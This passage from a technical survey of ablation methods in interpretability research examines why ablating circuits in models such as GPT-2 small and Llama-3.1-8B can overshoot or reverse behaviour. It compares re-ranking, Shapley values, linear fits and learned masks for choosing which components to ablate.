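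The full ablation therefore always ends at this baseline, but we still need to explain why ablating the circuit alone takes the model past it, to about −1.2. Ablating the remaining 118 heads as well must make up the difference, because the full ablation returns the model to roughly zero. Their change of sign and the circuit's overshoot are therefore the same fact. The result doesn't show that most of the 118 heads favour the wrong name, because a few of them could account for the whole 1.08.

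One plausible reason for the overshoot is that the wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once. The circuit discards the repeated name. Without the circuit, any remaining tendency to repeat names that are common in the text would favour "John". Ablations of other parts of GPT-2 small fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the repeated name. Knocking out any one of the other eleven MLPs had little effect, but knocking out all eleven left a logit difference of −1.1. No experiment has yet tested whether the repetition is the cause. One could test this by repeating the ablations on prompts that mention both names equally often.

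Misleading replacement values can also reverse a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with values from altered sentences. These heads carry two signals, the position of the repeated name and its identity, and in the altered sentences both pointed to the wrong name.

| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both original | 3.55 |
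| Original position, random identity | 2.45 |
| Inverted position, original identity | −0.99 |
| Both inverted | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Calling this "removing the S-inhibition heads" would suggest that removal reverses the model's answer, when the replacement caused later heads to discard the right name. The paired sentences in the 144-head experiment repeat no name, so they should not contain a reversed signal of this kind. But they contain three names of their own, and later components could still respond to those in unexpected ways.

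### The same pattern among connections

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had earlier reported a related result for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They tested whether removing a published circuit changes the model's score on a task more than removing a random set of edges does, then enlarged the random sets until they contained the whole model. For both IOI and the task about years, removing the whole model had less effect than removing the circuit.

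The pattern appeared when Shi and colleagues replaced each edge's signal with its value on a similar prompt, but not when they replaced it with zero. With zeros, the circuit stood out less from larger random sets. This difference would be expected if the baseline matters, because replacing every edge with its value on another prompt reproduces the model's normal output on that prompt, whereas zeroing every edge gives the same output for every prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge whether it is correct, and they suspect that the choice of comparison prompts influences the result.

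Shi and colleagues also removed edges from within the circuits, starting with those that had mattered least when removed on their own. The year circuit kept its original faithfulness, meaning how closely its score matches the full model's, until about half of its edges were gone. The IOI circuit kept its faithfulness until about 20% were gone, after which it rose and fell instead of declining steadily. They mention the negative name movers as a possible cause. Removing an edge that feeds a suppressor can undo some of the damage from removing an edge that feeds a name mover, so this curve probably involves suppressors as well as a baseline.

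### Single heads that change sides

Results from ablating a group of heads don't show which heads are responsible. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also measured the effect of ablating single heads, before and after ablating other heads. In the table, a positive number means that ablating the head lowers the logit difference, so the head supports the right name.

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Heads ablated first | Effect afterwards |
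|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2, a backup | −0.36 | three name movers | +0.24 |
| 10.7, a negative name mover | −1.25 | three name movers | +0.27 |
| 10.7 | −1.25 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.62 |
| 11.10, a negative name mover | −0.83 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.41 |

Removing the name movers reverses the sign of head 10.7's effect, as it does for head 11.2. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same reversal in head 10.7's direct effect, so the reversal does not depend on how later components react when head 10.7 is removed.

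Copy suppression may explain why head 10.7 switches from hurting to helping. In the intact model, the head suppresses "Mary", the name that earlier layers predict. If removing the name movers leaves "John" as the stronger prediction just before layer 10, the same behaviour would suppress "John" instead, which favours "Mary". Reading the two names' logits at that point would test this conjecture.

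Ablating head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, halves the opposition from both negative name movers. Like name movers, negative name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention, so losing one of those heads makes their attention less precise. The effect of removing a suppressor therefore depends on which supporting heads are already missing. Adding head 10.7 to an ablation of S-inhibition heads should produce a smaller rise than ablating it alone, and adding it to an ablation of the name movers should produce a further fall.

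Of the 26 circuit heads, five raise the logit difference when ablated alone: name mover 9.6, heads 9.0 and 11.2, and the two negative name movers. The other 21 lower it. The 26 separate effects sum to 5.66 and the joint effect is 4.75, so the sum gives the right direction and roughly the right size. It fails only for the next step, where removing still more heads helps, which no sum of single-head effects from the intact model would predict.

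Wang and colleagues' tests of the isolated circuit, with every head outside it already ablated, show a similar pair of reversals. Removing negative name mover 11.10 left a logit difference of 3.13, and removing 10.7 as well raised it to 4.07. Removing name movers 9.9 and 10.0 left a logit difference of 1.91, and removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised it to 2.11. The rise for 9.6 is small, but it appears under both mean ablation and replacement with values from a single sentence.

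A small experiment described in an online forum comment suggests that sign changes also occur outside IOI. It tested GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout, on sequences of ten random tokens repeated once. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads. Ablating head 6.1 raised the loss, as expected of a head that copies, while ablating heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 lowered it. Once head 6.1 was ablated, however, ablating the other three raised the loss.

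All four heads are in the same layer and cannot read one another's outputs, so the change must arise in later layers or in how the loss depends on the combined signal. The commenter guessed that the model uses the three heads' outputs differently when 6.1 is missing. The comment covers one model and one type of sequence, without random controls, so it is only a lead for further work.

### When the starting point decides the direction

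*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) studies a very different measurement, but it shows that drift to a baseline can easily look like a reversal. Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one with a token that a language model predicted from the neighbouring tokens. Two copies of the ring started with one token different and used the same random numbers, so any later difference between them came from that token. One measure, ignition, is how often the difference takes hold and spreads instead of dying out.

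In a fully trained model, ablating a block of early attention layers lowered ignition from 0.977 to 0.181. Ablating one more attention layer then raised ignition, and the increase was statistically significant for each of five different layers. These results seemed to show that removing still more of the network raises ignition.

Vera Zúñiga then repeated the test for two of these layers at five points in the model's training, where the early ablation left ignition at different levels. The further ablation moved ignition part of the way towards an intermediate value. If m is that value and b is a slope between 0 and 1,

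new value = m + b × (old value − m).

The fitted slopes were 0.57 for one layer and 0.72 for the other. If m is 0.5 and the slope b is 0.57, an old value of 0.18 rises to 0.32 and an old value of 0.9 falls to 0.73. Whether the same further ablation raises or lowers the value depends only on which side of m the model starts. The fully trained model happened to start near the bottom of the range, where nearly any change is upwards.

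The starting point does not fully explain the effect. At one earlier checkpoint, ignition after the first ablation was 0.581. Ablating one of the two layers lowered it to 0.397, while ablating the other raised it to 0.781, so the two layers cannot share the same intermediate value. Random error in the starting values would also pull a fitted slope below 1, even if the ablation only added a constant. Vera Zúñiga describes the pattern but proposes no mechanism for it.

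In the same study, ablating eight attention layers together raised a second measure, the rate at which the difference between the rings grows, by 0.345. But the separate effects of all 24 layers summed to a decrease of 0.224. None of the 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, so much of that sum may be noise. The sum also covers three times as many layers as the joint ablation, so a fairer test would compare the joint effect with the separate effects of the same eight layers.

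Drift can also favour one of two possible answers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealized network whose output depends on a condition that several components carry. Its main theorem determines which sets of these components, when removed, make the network give the same answer whether or not the condition holds, and which answer it gives. Suppose a model should answer "yes" when a condition holds and "no" otherwise, but damage makes it always answer "no". Accuracy then falls on prompts that call for "yes" and may rise on those that call for "no", so an experimenter who tests only the second kind could see an improvement. So far, the theory is hard to apply to a particular network. In 39 ablations of five trained networks, it was less accurate when interactions were stronger, but a cutoff that separated its successes from its failures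 in the first 14 ablations did not hold in the other 25.

### Does backfire become more common as the set grows?

If the effects add and the selection rule is better than chance, removing a larger set should push behaviour the wrong way less often. Suppose removing each selected component moves the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the effects are independent and normally distributed. The joint effect of removing k components then has a mean of 0.2k and a standard deviation of √k, which grows more slowly.

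| Components ablated | Average joint effect | Standard deviation | Chance that the set backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 42% |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 2% |

The chance that removing the next component moves the behaviour the wrong way is 42% at every set size. A sweep can therefore contain many steps in the wrong direction even when removing the whole set has the intended effect, so a study that counts backfires has to state whether it is counting single steps or whole sets.

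Interactions can change this conclusion, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the set size. But the strength of the interactions depends on which components are in the set, not just on how many there are. The joint effect of ablating GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups was about twice the sum of the separate effects. When Gong and colleagues ablated a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum.

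Some reversals near the end of a sweep are unavoidable, because every removal order ends at the same point, with no heads left. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes heads in the orders given by five rankings and five random permutations, and checks its code by testing whether all the curves meet at that endpoint. If a ranking pushes the behaviour past the endpoint, later removals must bring it back. In the IOI experiment, ablating the circuit first lowered the logit difference to about 1.08 below the endpoint, so removing the other 118 heads had to raise it by that amount.

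In the most direct comparison of small and large ablations, both moved behaviour in the same direction. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 small transformers with two or three layers, which could handle unfamiliar sequences by a rule based on nesting or by a simpler linear rule. Some of their heads had attention patterns that followed the nested structure. Ablating one type, which the paper calls violation-detecting heads, made the models rely less on the nesting rule, as their attention patterns would suggest. However, the models followed that rule more when another type, sign-matching heads, was ablated.

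The researchers replaced the attention patterns of one head at a time, or of all heads at once, with uniform or average attention. The effects went in the same directions either way, and in models with two or more of the nested heads, ablating all heads together tended to have the stronger effect. The larger set thus strengthened a reversed effect that was already present for single heads. The experiment did not test intermediate numbers of heads.

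Removing a larger set can also do more damage. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed increasing numbers of induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B while the model looked for repeated patterns in its prompt. Removing three or more lowered recall, the share of patterns it detected, by 75 to 77%. On inputs without a pattern, performance showed no clear trend as more heads were removed. A larger set gives more chances for an individual removal to push behaviour the wrong way, and once the set includes most of the components that support a behaviour, removing it can push the behaviour past the baseline. However, these experiments together do not support a general rule that larger sets backfire more often.

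### Does choosing by activation magnitude make it likelier?

No published sweep appears to have counted reversals while varying both the number of components removed and whether they were chosen by activation magnitude. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* varies the number removed, but none of its rankings uses activation magnitude. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes up to half of a model's heads and measures the logit difference, a signed measure that could reveal reversals, but it ranks heads by whether they respond to an argument's content or its abstract form. Eswar and colleagues' audit of weight rows and Ji and colleagues' search for keystone neurons, both described earlier, did remove growing shares of a model by activation magnitude. However, they measured whether the model still worked at all, which cannot show whether a particular behaviour moved in an unintended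 direction.

Without such an experiment, the arithmetic above gives only a conditional answer. Magnitude has no sign, so ranking by magnitude does not favour components that support a behaviour over components that oppose it. If the two kinds are equally common among the most active components, the average effect is zero, and ablating a set of any size has a 50% chance of backfiring. Random choice would have the same 50% chance, but the behaviour would move less when an ablation backfires, since smaller outputs permit only smaller effects. Using a signed rule such as attribution to pick only supporting components should backfire less often, as long as its estimates remain accurate as the set grows.

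Supporting and opposing components may not be balanced in practice. Highly active components could oppose a particular behaviour more or less often than others do, and this could vary between tasks. Normalization is one reason to expect more reversals when components are selected by magnitude, because removing large outputs unrelated to the answer can amplify whatever remains.

Anyone running a fair test would also have to decide whether to divide each effect by the size of the edit. Noël compared the most rarely active features of a trained autoencoder with features of an untrained one that were active equally often. Ablating the trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of ablating the untrained ones. When each effect was divided by the size of its edit, the ratio was 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant. A comparison between magnitude and another rule could reverse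 in the same way. Counting the prompts whose logit difference moved in the wrong direction would avoid the problem, because dividing by edit size cannot turn a rise into a fall.

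## Choosing a set jointly instead of taking the top of a ranking

When components interact, the k with the largest separate effects in the intended direction may not be the best set of k, although they would be if the effects added exactly. Two components that substitute for each other can both rank low, and two that depend on the same signal can both rank high. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced heads' attention with fixed patterns in a model with 144 heads. A small drop in performance from replacing one head did not necessarily predict the result of replacing many, although the model also trained further after the joint replacement.

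As sets get larger, there are soon too many to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million sets of five. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form about 9.3 trillion sets of five. Butler needed about 1.7 seconds to test one ablation of that model on 120 exam questions, so testing all of those sets would take roughly 500,000 years. Practical methods test a tiny share of the sets and differ in how they choose which ones to test.

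### Re-ranking after each removal

Iterative re-ranking, or greedy search, measures the components again after each removal. Given a measure of behaviour and a set size k, the experimenter

1. ablates each remaining component in turn, together with those already chosen;
2. adds the one whose ablation does the most further damage;
3. repeats both steps until the set has k members.

Choosing five of 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + 142 + 141 + 140 = 710 tests, compared with 144 for a one-time ranking.

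The extra tests can reveal a backup. Suppose a network's output is

5P + 3B(1 − P) + C,

where each component is 1 when present and 0 when ablated. P supplies 5, B supplies 3 only if P is missing, and C always supplies 1, so the intact output is 6.

| Loss from ablating | P | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the intact network | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| once P is gone | – | 3 | 1 |

A one-time ranking picks P and C, and ablating them leaves an output of 3. Re-ranking also picks P first but then picks B, and ablating P and B leaves an output of 1.

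Re-ranking fails when the components that matter most together have no effect when ablated individually. Suppose the output is 5 × max(P, B) + C, where each component is 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Ablating P or B alone does nothing, so re-ranking picks C first. P and B still appear useless in the next round, and ablating either one along with C leaves an output of 5. Ablating P and B together would have left 1.

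Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, compared the two procedures on Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed the five heads that each procedure chose and measured how many percentage points the score fell. The swearing score is the number of swear words in answers to 12 prompts that ask for them, as a percentage of the intact model's count.

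| Task | Intact score | Fall, one-time ranking | Fall, re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Programming | 58.4 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 100 | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 43.4 | 59.3 |
| Tests needed | | 1,024 | 5,120 |

Re-ranking did more damage on all four tasks. The difference was small in mathematics because both procedures selected the same two important heads, 16.21 and 15.13, which together account for a fall of about 35 points.

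In the swearing experiment, both procedures ranked head 2 of layer 11 first, and ablating that head alone lowered the score by 81.8 points. Also ablating the next four heads from the one-time ranking reduced the drop to 59.9 points, so removing them partly undid the damage. Re-ranking can avoid such additions because it tests each candidate with the earlier choices already ablated. With only 12 prompts, some of the difference may be noise. The experiment also doesn't show that re-ranking found backups, since Bair and colleagues do not report how much each head's effect grew after the earlier removals.

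Greedy search can also work in the opposite direction, by removing connections that a task doesn't need. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a method called ACDC that does this. It tests each connection between components and removes it if the score stays within a tolerance without it. If two connections are perfect substitutes, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order of testing.

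### Averaging over many subsets

Re-ranking measures a component's effect only alongside the removals already chosen. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages that effect over every order of removing all the components. In the first network above, B contributes 0 when removed before P and 3 when removed after it, so its value is 1.5. P contributes 2 when removed before B and 5 when removed after it, so its value is 3.5. C has a value of 1. The values add up to the intact output of 6, and the top two components are P and B.

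There are far too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Ablate them one after another and record how much each removal lowers performance.
3. Once performance falls below a floor, stop and count the remaining effects as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each component's effects.
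5. Keep sampling only the components whose estimates are still too uncertain to place them above or below the k-th largest value.

They applied this to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that each detect one pattern anywhere in an image), and replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. For individual classes such as "zebra", the method generally found more damaging sets than rankings by weight size, response size or single-ablation effect. The values can also be negative. In a model that classifies faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, as intended.

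The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The Inception-v3 estimate took 21 hours on 100 machines. The result is also a single ranking that is used for every set size. In the network with perfect substitutes, P and B each have a value of 2.5 and C has 1, so the top two are the best pair to ablate. But an experimenter who can ablate only one component should choose C, because ablating P or B alone does nothing.

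Stopping runs early further limits the range of removals the average covers. Most runs on Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 filters (about 9% of the total) had been removed, so the values barely reflect interactions that appear only after larger removals.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random subsets, all containing the same fraction of the components, and record the output on one example each time. They then use linear regression to find the weights w and constant b that best fit

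output ≈ b + sum of w over the components left in place.

The output is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. To test the fit, they ablate new random subsets of components and correlate the predicted outputs with the measured ones. The table compares these correlations with those from adding up single-ablation effects. They report the latter only for the three image classifiers. To fit the models, they ablate 10% of components in ResNet-18, 5% in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, and 2.5% in the two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

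| Model | Components | Share removed | Fitted linear model | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| | | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| | | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 1% | 0.89 | – |
| | | 5% | 0.83 | – |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 1% | 0.66 | – |
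| | | 5% | 0.58 | – |

This is the strongest evidence that joint effects can be nearly additive. Removing 5% of GPT-2's components means ablating more than 3,000 at once, and a plain sum still explains about 69% of the variation between such sets (0.83 squared). The fit may understate additivity, because the weights are estimated from 50,000 to 200,000 ablations per model and so contain some error. But each correlation is computed over test sets of the same size, so it measures how well the sum predicts differences between random sets of 5%. It could be high even if the predicted average damage from removing 5% were wrong.

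The fitted weights predict better than single-ablation effects because they partly account for interactions between components. Each weight gives a component's average effect when a few per cent of the other components are also missing, whereas a single ablation gives its effect when all the others are present.

### How a good fit can miss a backup

Suppose each component of the network 5P + 3B(1 − P) + C is missing from a random subset of the runs. B's fitted weight is then 3 times the share of runs without P.

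| Score | P | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear weight, 5% missing | 2.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Linear weight, 50% missing | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

At 5%, the linear model's predictions correlate with the true outputs at 0.96, yet it ranks B last. It predicts a loss of 2.3 from ablating P and B together, when the true loss is 5. Its errors are concentrated in the runs that lack both P and B. These runs make up only 0.25% of the total, but an experimenter who wants to disable the behaviour would be looking for that combination.

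The same thing could happen in GPT-2 small. A random set of seven heads, about 5% of the total, contains all three name movers about once in 14,000 draws, so the backup heads' response to losing all three would hardly affect the fit.

A linear model has a similar problem when a head's effect changes sign, because it gives each head only one weight. A model fitted to small ablations would miss the reversal among the heads outside the IOI circuit and wrongly predict that ablating all 144 heads does more damage than ablating the circuit alone.

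Additivity is therefore most plausible when the ablated set is a small, random part of the network and no component in it depends much on another. It can also hold for a deliberately chosen set if the set is small enough. Shah and colleagues used their weights to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, and removing them lowered accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while overall accuracy stayed roughly the same.

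Butler tested a much harsher case by zeroing about half of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Butler fitted a linear model and a model with interactions to the same 5,000 random ablations, which took about 2.5 hours to run. Using the model with interactions to select which heads to keep gave better results in every comparison, and interactions within a layer became more prominent in deeper layers. The measure was accuracy, which can itself create interactions, so the size of the ablation may not be the only reason interactions mattered.

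A linear fit needs far fewer tests if only a few components matter. Bair and colleagues add a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and use 100 to 200 ablations of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the 1,024 needed to test every head. For mathematics, they ablated about 2% of the heads in each of 100 runs, so each head was ablated only about twice. Averaged over three random seeds, ablating the chosen heads lowered the mathematics score by 40.6 points, programming by 11.7, swearing by 80.0 and rhyming by 18.3. The method beat the one-time ranking only on swearing. Trying all nine of their recommended settings would take 1,800 ablations, more than testing every head.

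A linear fit can be useful for ranking even when its predictions are poor. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a linear function to 200 ablations of a model with 1,152 heads, and calls the fit a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that heads act independently.

### Masks learned by optimization

A learned mask gives every component a gate between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact) and adjusts all the gates together by gradient descent, with the model's own weights fixed. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use one gate g per attention head and minimize

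loss on the task − λ · sum over heads of ln(g / (1 − g)),

with the logarithm limited to a fixed range. They first fit the gates with λ at zero. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive λ, which pushes gates open, and once with a negative λ, which pushes them shut. Heads that stay open under pressure to close support the task. Heads that stay shut under pressure to open interfere with it, and heads that follow the pressure are irrelevant. The fit takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

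Which heads are found to support a task depends on the random seed. On a set of syntax tasks, 68.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads supported the task in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each perform the same task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

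A set of components that is enough to perform a task need not be the set whose removal does the most harm. In the network 5 × max(P, B) + C, a mask can turn off B and keep the full output with only P and C. Ablating P and C instead leaves an output of 5, because B then determines the maximum.

A mask meant for ablation should therefore be trained on the damage that ablation does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which intervenes on the chosen set during training. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead intervenes on everything outside the set, and it outperformed two kinds of learned mask at finding circuits. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model scored higher than Matryoshka attribution and gradient-based estimates, but only about as well as ranking heads by the exact, signed effect of ablating each one alone. Training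 on whole sets that shrink step by step worked better than training on single components in all three models. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over the exact ranking was speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while measuring every head took 97.

### Top-ranked features in steering

Research on steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, gives further evidence that the top of a ranking may not be the best set. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) built such vectors from the k highest-scoring sparse autoencoder features, with k between 100 and 1,500. It tested four scoring rules on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with tasks such as changing the sentiment of a text or making it less toxic. Success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and it did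 not rise consistently with k under any of the rules.

They then fixed k at 100 on Gemma-2-2B, kept the top 50 features, and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. They drew 32 sets this way, and some beat the actual top 100. This result is weaker than it first appears, because with 32 attempts a few sets would probably beat the top 100 by luck even if the ranking were sound.

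Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features, some with low scores. They therefore replaced part of each top-k set with close neighbours of the highest-ranked features, giving the neighbours less weight. Average success rose by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points across all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring rule.

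These results apply to ablation only by analogy, because they come from steering, which adds a signal instead of removing one. A steering vector can work with only some of the features that represent a concept, but an ablation that misses a few may leave the concept largely in place. Split features could therefore matter more for ablation than for steering, but testing this would require ablating top-ranked features with and without their neighbours.
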